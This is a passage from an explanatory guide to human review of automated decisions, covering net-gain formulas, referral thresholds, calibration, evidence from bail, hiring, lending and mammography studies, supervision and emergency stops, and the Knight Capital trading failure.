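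Requiring a person also delays decisions, and who loses from the delay depends on the decision. Software can pay a refund in seconds, but a refund claim that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday for a clerk. If a caseworker must approve each new benefit award, the claimant waits without money. If she must approve each decision to stop a benefit, the claimant keeps receiving money during the wait, and the agency overpays if stopping the benefit was right.

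Reviewers are less consistent than a fixed rule. One clerk accepts a photograph of a broken toaster and another insists that the customer send it back, so the result depends on who opens the claim. Reviewers also mistakenly override correct decisions, which matters most in simple cases because the software gets nearly all of them right.

The drawback that organisations most easily overlook is that simple cases take attention from hard ones. If 300 of the benefit agency's 400 daily proposals are simple, then at six minutes each they use up 30 of the team's 40 working hours. Without them, the caseworkers would have 24 minutes for each of the other 100. The agency gives up more than six minutes' wages on each simple case, because a caseworker might have used that time to find a serious mistake elsewhere.

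### The net gain from reviewing one case

Adding monetary values to the earlier formula for error rates shows whether a review saves more than it costs. As before, *e* is the software's error rate and *f* is the false-override rate, but *d* is now the catch rate and *c* is the cost of the review. Each corrected error saves *L*, the loss it would have caused. Review therefore saves an average of *e* × *d* × *L* per case.

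Each false override causes a loss of *K*, which takes away (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K* on average. Every review also costs *c* in working time and delay, whether or not it changes anything. The net gain from reviewing one case is

*B* = *e*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*K* − *c*.

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Toaster refund | Disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate, *e* | 2% | 2% |
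| Catch rate, *d* | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from an error that stands, *L* | £20 | £5,000 |
| False-override rate, *f* | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a false override, *K* | £20 | £500 |
| Cost of review and delay, *c* | £2 | £30 |
| Average gain from corrected errors | £0.20 | £50.00 |
| Average loss from false overrides | £0.20 | £4.90 |
| Net gain per case, *B* | about −£2 | about +£15 |

Over 10,000 refunds, the software makes 200 mistakes. The clerk corrects 100 of them but changes 98 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the shop pays £20,000 for her reviews and still has 198 errors. Even a clerk who caught every error and never made a false override would save only 40p a case, compared with the £2 each review costs. That 40p pays for about a minute and a half of her time.

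In the benefit case, *L* covers the consequences when the agency wrongly stops a payment, such as debts, a lost home and the official's time on the appeal. *K* might be a month's payment to someone who no longer qualifies. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, the agency gains about £15 from each review. If the catch rate drops to 30 per cent, the gain from corrected errors falls to £30, which only just covers the cost of the review. After false overrides, the agency loses about £5 on each review, even though the claimant has as much to lose as before.

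Large stakes alone therefore do not justify review. They make each caught error worth more, but the reviewer must still catch enough errors. In this example, she must catch about 35 per cent to break even. In the mammography experiment, only the most experienced radiologists exceeded that figure, though reading a benefit file is a different task. The result also depends on the software's error rate. If an upgrade halves that rate to 1 per cent and nothing else changes, *B* falls from +£15 to about −£10.

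Cheaper review can be worthwhile even if it catches fewer errors. If the agency halves the time per file, so that *c* falls to £15, and the catch rate drops to 30 per cent, it still gains about £10 a case, but it loses about £5 if the rate drops to 15 per cent. The agency could also spend the money on better records and testing instead. Reviewing 10,000 files at £30 each costs £300,000 and prevents 100 wrongful stops. If spending the same sum on records and testing would halve the software's errors, it would prevent just as many, with no false overrides.

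An agency that looks only at its own budget may put *L* close to zero, because a wrongful stop saves it money unless the claimant appeals. The calculation makes sense for a public body only if *L* includes the claimant's loss. The catch rate is uncertain. In the benefit example, a test with 100 planted errors has a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, which raises or lowers the net gain by £10 a case. A measured rate of 50 per cent could therefore mean a net gain of about £5 to £25 a case.

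### Overrides that made results worse

The false-override rates in the two examples are low, but in some real workplaces people override software often and mostly to bad effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The law directs these judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Software scores each defendant and recommends release or detention, and the judge may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

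Measuring whether these overrides helped is difficult, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those defendants provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, so a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient.

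On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, higher than if the software had chosen whom to release. When judges overrode the software, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had tossed a coin. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

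The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, and in similar cases. They seem to have made better use of information the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, treats the finding about extra information as suggestive because it rests on only 62 judges.

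The study covers one city, and the software's results are estimates. The judges also had little opportunity to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. A caseworker who telephones the claimant has a better chance of learning something new.

Hiring is closer to a simple decision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a better-rated one went without a job. They measured success mainly by how long people stayed, because half left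 within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. But among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The hires of a manager one standard deviation above the average in exceptions stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired people who stayed longer. Better-rated applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red-rated people hired ahead of them. The researchers found no sign in hourly output, available for only some of the firms, that the people hired as exceptions were more productive.

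Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, which weakens their evidence. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, this counted as an exception even though the manager had not chosen to make one. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. However, the firms did not assign exceptions at random, and the researchers warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

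### When overrides help

Newer field studies show more mixed results. The Chinese lender let software decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then gave the final decision back to loan officers because the software was rejecting too many applicants. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the same loans would have earned on the software's terms. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median effect was almost zero and the officers did better in 52 per cent of cases, but a minority of very bad decisions pulled the average down.

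Much as in the formula, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, even before counting the officer's half hour. The officers added more value when their notes contained information the software didn't have, such as a family's willingness to help repay. They added less when they were behind their colleagues in approvals, when they had personal connections with borrowers, and during the busiest hours. The comparison is seriously limited because the sample contains only approved loans. The software had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them, so its profit on those loans is hypothetical.

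Well-chosen overrides can raise accuracy even when the software is already good. In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes his field experiment with loan officers. The officers improved on the software by correcting a small number of its mistakes, mainly where the factors it gave for a recommendation seemed to contradict one another. Officers who could see those factors chose their overrides better, without making many more of them. They rejected fewer qualified applicants and did not approve significantly more who later defaulted. Overriding too often made the decisions worse. The interview supports the direction of these results, but it gives no effect sizes from which to estimate *d* or *f*.

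The evidence for involving people is stronger in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for only some of the families. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it freed them to think about what had recently changed in a family.

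The trial compares teams with and without the software, so the 21 per cent measures the effect of giving people the software. Grimon and Mills had to estimate the effect of adding people to the software, because letting the software decide alone was legally and practically impossible. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. The teams had about five members, who discussed each case and had information that the software lacked. In college advising, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, likewise estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions at Georgia State University plausibly drew on things the software could not know, such as a student's money troubles. Their statistical test checks only a necessary condition for expertise, so passing it does not prove that the advisers' choices helped.

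In most of the successful cases, unlike the failures, people had information the system lacked and were free from pressure to reach a particular answer. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports the same pattern in forecasting. Managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and harmed them when other people's interests influenced the result. Simple decisions leave people little room to improve the result. If a shop's records contain everything that bears on a refund, a clerk who departs from the rule is either correcting an error in how it was applied or making one herself.

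### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

The formula puts a price on the result of a decision. Some arguments for a human decision instead concern how the organisation treats the person affected, and would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that someone who is given a life sentence or refused cover for life-saving treatment is owed a decision by a person who understands what it means for that individual's life. Without this, she says, they are denied "recognition respect", the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. Software can produce the correct sentence, but it cannot take responsibility for imposing it. Susienka adds that judges and doctors who hand over such decisions gradually lose the habit of moral judgement.

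Susienka's argument covers high-stakes decisions, especially where somebody already has a duty of care, as a doctor does to a patient. It gives the shop no reason to put a clerk on toaster refunds. The case for requiring a person is stronger for a disability benefit, because the claimant depends on the agency for her living. Yet an official who approves her file in seconds gives her no recognition either, and Susienka doubts that asking people to check software's output would be enough. A harder objection is that a person may decide less accurately than the software. Some claimants would surely prefer a correct automated decision to a considerate but wrong human one, and the appeal to dignity does not establish how many extra mistakes are acceptable in exchange for a human decision.

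A right to be heard is easier to combine with accuracy. The claimant who was in hospital can explain why her form is late, and the explanation may change the result, which appears in the formula as a higher catch rate. But people who lose also care about being able to put their case to somebody who must listen. An appeal gives them that chance only after the payments have stopped. That may be soon enough if the dispute is over a refund, but a claimant who cannot pay her rent may need to be heard earlier.

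The averages in the formula can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose the benefit software's 2 per cent error rate combines 1 per cent for nine-tenths of claimants with 11 per cent for the remaining tenth, perhaps people whose medical records come from abroad. With the other invented figures unchanged, review loses about £10 a case for the majority and gains about £240 a case for the minority, so the overall average is still a gain of £15. If the average were negative, an agency that looked only at that figure might abolish review even for the people who need it.

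Reviewers do not necessarily correct such unfairness. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who are warned when the software's prediction about an applicant is uncertain. A lender may use local knowledge to approve someone whom the software underrates because it has data on few similar people. The lender may also refuse someone the software would have approved, and if this happens more often to members of a protected group, they end up worse off than under the software alone. The agency must therefore measure catch rates and false overrides separately for each group, which takes many more test cases.

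Trust is another possible reason to require a person, though a weaker one. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to test whether customers benefit from a human adviser's involvement in investment advice produced with AI. They conclude that the benefit came largely from the emotional appeal a person's presence gave the advice. The bank and its customers may both value that appeal. But if customers trust advice more because a person delivers it, and that person has done little to improve it, their trust is misplaced.

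An agency may still keep a caseworker when the formula gives −£5 a case. That costs £50,000 over 10,000 cases, which the agency can defend if it says what the money is for. The reason also determines the caseworker's job. If she is there so that claimants can be heard, she has to speak to them before the payment stops. A quicker approval screen would save money only by cutting out those conversations, which are what the agency is paying for.

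## The system decides clear cases and refers the rest to a person

The benefit agency can review only some of its files. A review is more useful when the software is more likely to be wrong, and that likelihood varies from case to case. Under referral, the software decides the cases where an error is unlikely and passes the others to a caseworker.

### How a referral works

The software first produces a decision and an estimate of the chance that this decision is wrong. A learned model can usually supply the estimate. If it gives a 93 per cent probability that a refund claim is genuine, paying the claim has a 7 per cent chance of being wrong. A fixed rule gives no probability, but staff can work out from past cases how often it was wrong when, say, two records disagreed. The decision takes effect at once if the estimate is below a set threshold, and the case joins a person's queue if it is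 above. If the software cannot produce an estimate, perhaps because a scanned form is unreadable, the case should also go to a person.

The threshold follows from the net-gain formula, by which a review is worth its cost when

*e*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*K* + *c*.

Here *e* is the chance of error in the single case instead of the average over all cases. The other letters keep their meanings: *d* is the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error that stands, *f* the false-override rate, *K* the loss from a false override and *c* the cost of a review. Collecting the terms with *e* on the left gives *e*·(*d*·*L* + *f*·*K*) > *c* + *f*·*K*. The organisation should therefore refer a case when

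*e* > (*c* + *f*·*K*) / (*d*·*L* + *f*·*K*).

With the invented figures for the toaster refund, the threshold is £2.20 divided by £10.20, or about 22 per cent. For the disability benefit it is £35 divided by £2,505, or about 1.4 per cent. The shop should therefore let its software settle a claim with a one-in-five chance of a mistake, while the agency should refer any file where the chance exceeds about one in 70. If *c* is greater than *d*·*L*, the threshold is above 100 per cent and no case is worth referring. At the shop, this applies to any item that costs less than £4.

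Suppose the agency's software proposes stopping benefits in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 200 of them. It correctly estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of error for 8,000 of the cases and an 8 per cent chance for the other 2,000.

| | No review | Review of all files | Referral of 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a caseworker reads | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful stops that stand | 200 | 100 | 120 |
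| False overrides | 0 | 98 | 18 |
| Net gain compared with no review | – | £151,000 | £331,000 |

Referral more than doubles the net gain, but 20 more claimants wrongly lose their payments than under full review. Preventing those 20 wrongful stops would take 8,000 more reviews at £30 each, or £12,000 per claimant. An agency willing to pay this has set *L* too low at £5,000. The agency could also use some of the time saved to review the 2,000 referred files more thoroughly. If this raised the catch rate for those files from 50 to 62.5 per cent, wrongful stops would fall back to 100.

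A perfect reviewer would catch every error and never reverse a correct decision, so *d* would be 1 and *f* would be 0. The threshold then falls to *c*/*L*, which is 10 per cent for the refund and 0.6 per cent for the benefit. This is the reject rule that Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the cost-based form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a program that classifies cases should abstain when the expected loss from its answer exceeds the fixed cost of abstaining. For any given error rate, no other rule refers fewer cases. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, so a manager can see in advance how many more files a stricter threshold would send to caseworkers and how many fewer errors would go unreviewed. Both thresholds above are more than twice as high as Chow's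 because real reviewers make mistakes, so a review prevents less loss.

### Calibration and confident errors

A threshold works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is wrong. Of 1,000 decisions with an estimated 2 per cent chance of error, about 20 should be wrong. If the benefit software puts the chance at 1 per cent when it is really 3 per cent, the files fall below the threshold and nobody reads them, although each review would have gained about £40. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

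To check calibration, the agency can group past files by their estimates, establish the right answer for each file and count the errors in each group. It has to include files that no caseworker saw at the time, because it can't check the estimates for clear cases using only referred files. Checking low estimates takes many files. If the agency finds 10 errors in 1,000 files, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, so the agency can't tell whether it is above or below a threshold of 1.4 per cent.

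Like an average error rate, an estimate that is right overall can hide errors concentrated in one group. If all ten errors in those 1,000 files concern the 50 claimants with foreign medical records, the system is wrong in 20 per cent of their cases, yet no caseworker sees their files.

The most dangerous mistakes in a referral system are those to which the software gives a low chance of error. Suppose it matches the claimant to the employment record of another woman with the same name and date of birth. A matching record of full-time work settled the question in nearly all past cases, so the software may estimate the chance of error at 0.1 per cent. Her file would not reach a caseworker even if the threshold were halved to 0.7 per cent. A doctor's letter that never reached the database has the same effect, because the software cannot take it into account.

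The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over control in unusual situations. Many cannot reliably assess their own limits, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way to pass the case to a person. The EDPS cites the example of a symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied to a general practice service of Britain's National Health Service. In 2018 the health regulator reported that the program had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients who are falsely reassured by such a program have little reason to ask a doctor.

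Organisations can reduce this risk with referral rules that do not depend on the estimate. The agency could refer every file in which the software matched two records by name and date of birth alone, or in which the medical evidence is more than a year old. These rules catch only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of, so the agency also has to check some of the clear cases afterwards.

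### Referring to the reviewer's strengths

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case handed over, but a reviewer may be good at some cases and poor at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", which trains the software to account for these differences. In one of the paper's examples, a program that looks for skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A simple reject rule would send these images to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

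The method adds up the losses of the whole process:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × software's loss + *s* × reviewer's loss],

where *s* is 1 if the software refers the case and 0 if it decides. Training then adjusts both the software's answers and its choice of *s* to make the total as small as possible. Madras and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as a reject rule with a fixed penalty if the reviewer's loss is the same in every case. They describe two ways to build such a system. The simpler one keeps an existing model and sets two thresholds on its score, so that the software refuses below the lower one, grants above the upper one and refers everything in between. The other trains a separate referral function that also looks at the details of the case, which matters when the reviewer's accuracy depends on them.

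In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a related method that treats referral as one more answer the model can give, so a single round of training covers both deciding and referring.

The benefit agency could apply the idea without any new training by using a different catch rate in the threshold formula for each type of case. Suppose caseworkers correct 70 per cent of the software's errors about back injuries but only 10 per cent of those about mental illness. The thresholds for referral are then about 1 per cent and 7 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of error, the agency should refer a back injury case but let the software decide a mental illness case.

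That result minimises losses with the present staff, but it is hard to defend to the claimants. People with a mental illness would lose their chance of a human decision because the agency's caseworkers are bad at judging their cases. Madras and colleagues recommend something similar on grounds of fairness. If the reviewer is biased against a group and the software is less so, they argue, the software should refer that group's cases less often. This may well protect the group from biased decisions, but it also makes it easier for the agency to leave the bias uncorrected instead of training the caseworkers or bringing in someone who knows the subject.

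The study also provides little evidence of how the method performs with real staff. Because data on real decisions were hard to obtain, Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of reviewer: one accurate and better informed than the software, one strongly biased, and one inconsistent. Learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. The simulated reviewers kept the same habits throughout the experiment, but caseworkers leave, learn and get tired, so an agency would have to keep measuring their catch rates.

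### When only a person may refuse

Some organisations let software grant requests but leave refusals to a person. Cigna's claims system, described earlier, is an example.

The threshold formula supports treating decisions to stop and to continue a benefit differently. When the software proposes to stop a benefit, an uncorrected error costs £5,000 and a false override £500. When it proposes to continue one, these amounts are reversed, because the error is now a month's overpayment and the false override is a wrongful stop. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for continuing is £80 divided by £300, or about 27 per cent. The agency should refer a proposed stop at a 1.4 per cent chance of error, but let the software continue payments when the chance of error is below 27 per cent.

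A rule that a person must make every refusal goes further, because it sets the second threshold at zero. For the 8,000 proposed stops with a 0.5 per cent chance of error, the agency would lose about £22 on each review. The best argument for accepting this loss is that the estimate may be wrong. If the real error rate in those files is 2 per cent, each review gains £15. Under this rule, a caseworker also sees every proposed stop based on a mistaken identity, even when the software gives a low chance of error. The rule does not depend on calibration, and staff and claimants can understand it without knowing statistics.

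The argument assumes that a wrong grant does little harm, which is often untrue. A lender that wrongly approves a loan may leave the borrower with a debt she cannot repay, and a claimant who receives a benefit by mistake may have to pay back months of it. A wrong grant can also harm other people, as when a court releases a defendant who then attacks somebody. In cancer screening, the favourable result, an all-clear, does the most damage if it is wrong. The organisation should therefore have a person decide whichever outcome could cause the harm that is hardest to undo, and that may be the grant. People who want to cheat will also study what the software accepts, so a shop that automatically approves refunds under £30 should expect more claims for £29.

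When caseworkers make all the refusals, applicants who will be turned down wait longer for a decision they can challenge. People who deserve a grant also wait longer if their files are not simple enough for the software to approve. Suppose the software immediately grants 80 per cent of valid applications from people with domestic medical records but only 40 per cent from those with foreign records. Caseworkers may eventually grant all the rest, so the final decisions look equally fair, but valid applicants with foreign records are three times as likely to have to wait without money. An agency should compare waiting times between groups as well as outcomes.

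Requiring a person to issue all refusals also achieves little if that person merely signs them, as former Cigna doctors said they did. The rule ensures only that a person handles each refusal, so its value depends on the same conditions as case-by-case approval.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides unusually strong evidence on using software to direct human attention. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although most show no cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either this double reading or a procedure that used AI.

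In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went through the usual double reading. The readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which readers saw only after examining the image without the marks. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests.

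An interim safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, covered the first 80,033 women. It gives these figures for the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

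The score separated the cases well. About 7 per cent of examinations scored 10, and these included 85 per cent of the cancers found. The software's makers had designed each score to cover about a tenth of examinations. A hospital that plans its staffing around such a scale should first check how the scores are distributed among its own patients.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers all the women in the trial. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the group screened with AI and 109,692 in the group without it, or 44.2 per cent fewer with AI. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, and the rate of false alarms did not differ significantly. The trial did not measure working time, but Lång and colleagues estimate from the interim figures that, at 50 examinations an hour, the reduction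 in readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some of the cancers would never have caused symptoms. Radiologists found 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue in the AI group, compared with 45 in the other group. Lång and colleagues had already warned that such findings could lead to unnecessary treatment. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because about half of the increase was in high-grade cases and low-grade cases did not become more frequent.

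The main question was whether fewer readings would miss more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the condition, set in advance, that the rate with AI should be at most 20 per cent higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better.

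Gommers and colleagues also found that screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. These figures count a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, so its value depends on how many of those women needed treatment. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women received an all-clear.

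The trial's design does not separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. Directing the second reader to high-risk images explains most of the saving in work, but the marks may account for many of the extra cancers detected. Lång and colleagues deliberately told readers the score so that they would be more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. They took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that this caused no harmful automation bias. The false-alarm rate does not measure how many cancers readers missed because the score was low, so the later count of interval cancers is better evidence. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could still grow over time. The trial used one reading centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

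In the interim analysis, letting the software clear images with scores of 1 to 7 by itself would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed six of the cancers that were detected. The true number missed could be higher, because a single reader found those six after seeing a low score and may have overlooked others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. Letting AI decide the clear cases may save less work than one would expect. According to RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography*, one study tested several possible procedures, including one in which AI cleared low-risk women, recalled high-risk ones and left only those at moderate risk to people. This procedure reduced the workload by 49.7 per cent, not much more than MASAI achieved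 with a person reading every image, although the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Hard cases and long queues

A caseworker who reads only referred files needs more time for each, so an agency that bases its staffing on the time an average file takes will have too few people. She also finds errors more often, which may keep her attentive. In the earlier example, 8 per cent of the referred files contain an error, compared with 2 per cent of all files. The difference was far greater in Sweden, where radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10 and one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7.

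A caseworker who never sees an ordinary file may lose her sense of what is normal and start to find routine details suspicious. New caseworkers also have no easy files to learn from. To help with both problems, the agency can give every caseworker a few clear cases each week, which also provides a check on the software. Harder cases don't always make people overcautious. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would pass more cases to a meeting of two colleagues, but the share of cases sent to these meetings did not change.

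Queues are a more predictable problem. Five caseworkers who spend 24 minutes on each file can handle 100 referrals a day. Suppose the software can't process a new medical form reliably, and referrals rise to 130 a day for four weeks, leaving a backlog of 600 files, or six days' work. If referrals then return to 100 a day, the backlog never shrinks, because the team has no spare capacity. If the team could handle ten more files a day, it would clear the backlog in 12 weeks. Referrals tend to surge when something unfamiliar has happened, which is also when the software's decisions in the supposedly clear cases should be trusted least.

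If managers do nothing, caseworkers will probably work faster. At 130 files a day they have about 18 minutes for each, and their catch rate may fall without anyone noticing. Raising the threshold is more honest, since the agency can then state which files it has stopped reading. Managers can use the formula to work out how far to raise it. A review that displaces another costs more than the wages spent on it, and if *c* rises from £30 to £100, the threshold for a benefit stop rises from 1.4 to about 4.2 per cent. Managers should decide on such changes before a surge, along with the order in which caseworkers take files and the longest acceptable wait.

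Agencies also have to decide what happens to the claimant in the meantime. If payment continues until a caseworker has decided, the delay costs the agency money but doesn't harm the claimant. For a new application, the equivalent is a provisional payment, which the agency may never recover if the claim fails. Some agencies may be tempted to clear the queue by letting a proposal to stop payment take effect if nobody opens the file within ten days. The system would then be deciding those cases itself, supervised by caseworkers too busy to check them.

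## The system decides while a person watches and can stop it

When the system issues refunds under supervision, the shop's duty manager watches the refund totals rather than individual claims, so she will miss a single wrong refund. Her job is to notice when the system as a whole has gone wrong and stop it before the losses grow.

### From fault to stop

Suppose a faulty update makes the program pay refunds that the shop does not owe. Ending the damage requires six things. The fault has to produce a signal, such as a jump in refunds per minute, and the manager has to notice it. She then has to recognise that it indicates a fault and not, say, the usual rush after Christmas. She needs the authority to halt payments on her own at any hour. She has to act, using a control that she can find and that works. Finally, the halt must leave the system in a safe state, where nothing gets worse while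 staff look for the cause.

The manager stops the fault only if every one of these steps succeeds. Suppose five of the steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, but she notices the signal only 30 per cent of the time. Her chance of stopping the fault is then 0.95⁵ × 0.30, or about 23 per cent. Perfecting the other five steps would raise it only to 30 per cent, while raising her chance of noticing to 95 per cent would raise it to about 74 per cent. An organisation should therefore test each step separately and improve the least reliable one first.

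Some faults produce no signal. If the benefit software has wrongly stopped 2 per cent of payments since its first day, the daily totals look normal because they have always included these errors. Supervision can catch sudden changes, but finding a constant error requires checking individual cases.

Whether it is safe to stop the system also depends on what the system does. When the shop halts refunds, customers wait a little longer. If the agency halts software that stops benefits, claimants keep their money, but if it halts the software that pays them, thousands of people may miss their rent. The agency needs a fallback for that case, such as repeating last month's payments.

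### The loss before the stop

The damage from a fault depends on how fast the system works and how long it runs:

loss = decisions per minute × minutes until the stop × share wrong × loss from each wrong decision.

In an invented example, the program at a very large shop pays 200 refunds a minute for 45 minutes. If 30 per cent are wrong and each wrong refund costs £20, the shop loses 200 × 45 × 0.3 × £20 = £54,000, or £1,200 a minute.

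The manager might take 25 of the 45 minutes to notice the problem, 12 to understand it, five to get a director's permission and three to stop the payments. An alarm that cuts the time to notice the problem to two minutes would reduce the loss to £26,400. Letting the manager stop the payments without permission would save another £6,000.

The shop can also build in limits that work without her. Suppose it normally pays 140 refunds a minute, all correct, and the fault adds 60 wrong ones. Each row below changes only one thing.

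| Limit | What changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £54,000 |
| Rate limit of 150 refunds a minute | Decisions per minute fall from 200 to 150 | £40,500 |
| Block on second refunds for the same order, which stops half the wrong ones | Wrong refunds fall from 60 to 30 a minute | £27,000 |
| At most £10 paid at once, the rest the next day | Loss from each wrong refund falls from £20 to £10 | £27,000 |
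| All payments held for 30 minutes | Minutes of wrong payments fall from 45 to 15 | £18,000 |
| Automatic halt when spending in a five-minute period reaches £16,000 | Minutes until the stop fall from 45 to 4 | £4,800 |

A spending cap can stop a fault sooner if it applies over a shorter period. The shop normally pays out £168,000 an hour, so an hourly cap might be £180,000. With the fault, the program spends £4,000 a minute and reaches that cap after 45 minutes, no sooner than the manager would have stopped it. The five-minute cap stops it after four minutes if the fault begins at the start of a five-minute period. These limits should also run in a separate program, because a faulty update could otherwise disable them too.

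Automatic halts sometimes stop a system that is working properly, which makes customers wait for no reason. For refunds, this delay does little harm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't simply shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary, however much it costs. She argues that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

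### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

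Knight's routing software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the loss, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. The eighth server still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it. A change in 2005 had left the old code unable to detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. The router produced over four million trades from 212 small customer orders.

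Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

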